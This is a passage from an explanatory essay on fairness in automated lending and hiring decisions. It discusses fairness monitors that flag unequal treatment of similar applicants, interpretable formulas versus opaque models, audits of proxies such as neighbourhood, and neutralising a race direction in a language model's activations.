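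The monitor needs to run the software many times, but it doesn't need access to its inner workings. It detects when the software treats similar applicants differently, but not bias that was already in the grades or that Unica adds herself. Unica also has to judge each alert, because there may be a good reason for the difference.

The monitor's alerts depend on the definition of similarity, so it can catch a proxy only if someone has already doubted that the factor should count. Nadia scores 3, and an invented applicant with the same debt in neighbourhood 0 scores 2. If the lender has specified that neighbourhood is irrelevant, the distance between these applicants is 0 and the monitor alerts the reviewer. If the lender counts neighbourhood as a real difference and permits a one-point gap for it, the monitor does not alert the reviewer.

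Courts have the same difficulty. Under US law, they often have to decide whether an employer treated a worker worse than a "similarly situated" person. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* quotes a federal appeals court that asked in 2019 how similar the two must be.

Unica's university is hypothetical, so the example can't show how real reviewers would respond to alerts. In the loan experiments, a general warning that the algorithm was biased did little to help people correct it. An alert about Nadia could be more specific and state that the lender would have approved her at another address.

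### Models simple enough to read

A lender could also avoid opaque models altogether. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) recommends using interpretable models instead and warns that explanations of black boxes could do lasting harm. If Nadia's lender publishes its formula internally, a committee can read it once, before anyone applies, and ask why it includes neighbourhood, rather than relying on thousands of rushed reviewers to ask later.

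The committee can read the formula to find every direct use of ethnicity and see exactly whom a factor affects. But the formula doesn't show who lives in neighbourhood 1, so the committee also needs group statistics. The inputs must also mean something to a reader, so a short formula based on the brightness of individual X-ray pixels wouldn't help.

The usual objection to readable models is that they make more mistakes. Buijsman cites studies against this, but they don't prove that readable models are always as accurate, and the gap may be larger for images than for a table of debts and incomes. A lender can measure the gap by training a readable model and an opaque one, then comparing them on past loans that neither was trained on. If the readable model is right 84% of the time and the opaque one 85%, the readable model makes ten more mistakes per 1,000 decisions.

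Even a real loss of accuracy wouldn't settle the choice. *Disciplining deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) disputes the common assumption that a formal trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, or between accuracy and fairness, directly implies a conflict between the underlying values. One reason to agree is that accuracy measures how well a model matches the records. If past officers recorded defaults more diligently in neighbourhood 1, a model that reproduces those records gains accuracy without getting better at identifying who repays.

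How people use a model also matters. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* treats opacity in medicine as a problem to the extent that it may prevent models from working on new patients or clinicians from using them well. On that view, a hospital should compare the decisions doctors make when using each model. The less accurate model could be the better choice if doctors recognised its mistakes more often.

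### Changing a model's internal representation

A language model that reads résumés can't be reduced to a short formula, but researchers can intervene in its calculations. As it reads, the model turns a résumé into long lists of numbers, called *activations*. Race or sex may correspond to a direction in these lists, much as north is a direction on a map. One way to find and neutralise it has three steps:

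1. Run the model on many résumés that differ only in a racial cue, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. The difference, rescaled to length 1, is the direction *v*.
3. For each new résumé with activations *h*, replace *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v* − *m*)*v*, where *m* is the midpoint between the two groups along *v*.

Every résumé then has the same value, *m*, in that direction, and the rest of its activations stay as they were. The model continues its calculation from there.

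The intervention can also test whether race influenced a decision. If the model rejects April, the applicant from a historically Black college, but recommends her once the direction is neutral, its representation of race probably contributed to the rejection. This test could work even if the model inferred her race from her college and never mentioned race. Karvonen and Marks provide some evidence for the approach, since neutralising race this way shrank the gap between applicants from different colleges.

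The method requires access to the model's internals, which an employer who rents a model from its developer usually doesn't have. It also removes only what lies along the chosen direction, and the model may represent race elsewhere. Removing the direction may also remove legitimate information, such as fluency in a language that a job requires. An employer would have to audit the outcomes again and check that the model could still distinguish good candidates from bad ones.

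### Telling the reviewer where to look

These methods are more useful together. Nadia's lender could start with an audit, which would reveal the 24-point gap between the groups. It could then trace the gap to neighbourhood by reading the formula or, if the model were opaque, by removing one input at a time. The lender could delete neighbourhood or, if it believed that neighbourhood carried some real information about default, keep the factor and set a monitor to alert the reviewer whenever it decided a case.

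The alert for Nadia might read: "An application with this debt is refused at this address but approved in neighbourhood 0. Most residents of neighbourhood 1 belong to group B." The second sentence comes from the audit and was not in any explanation of her score.

Alerts also make unfair cases less rare among those a reviewer sees. Take the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them unfair, and a reviewer who objects to 70% of the unfair ones and 10% of the fair ones. Suppose a monitor flags 18 of the unfair recommendations and 49 of the fair ones. If the reviewer does equally well on these 67 cases, the results are:

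| | Unfair, caught | Fair, wrongly stopped | Objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing all 1,000 | 14 | 98 | 12.5% |
| Reviewing the 67 flagged cases | 13 | 5 | 72% |

The reviewer would also have 15 times as long for each case. These figures are optimistic, because a fair recommendation that the monitor wrongly flags may mislead the reviewer too. Reviewers may also come to assume that a case without an alert is fine. The lender should mix in a random sample of unflagged cases to help show what the monitor misses.

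An audit has to cover every point where the system treats people differently, not just final refusals. Buijsman proposes letting AI pay some insurance claims and pass the rest to an employee, so an audit of that system would need to check whose claims the employee scrutinises.

People still have to choose the measure of fairness, define which applicants count as similar, and decide whether the information in a proxy is worth its effect on a group. A reviewer has to judge whether an alert points to a real injustice or to a relevant difference between applicants. Someone also has to decide what to do about past refusals. An audit can't identify the people who lost loans because of their address, but the lender can use its formula to find them. They are the applicants from neighbourhood 1 who owed more than half a year's income but no more than a full year's. They make up 32% of group B's applicants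 and 8% of group A's, and Nadia is one of them. The lender could write to all of them and offer to reconsider.
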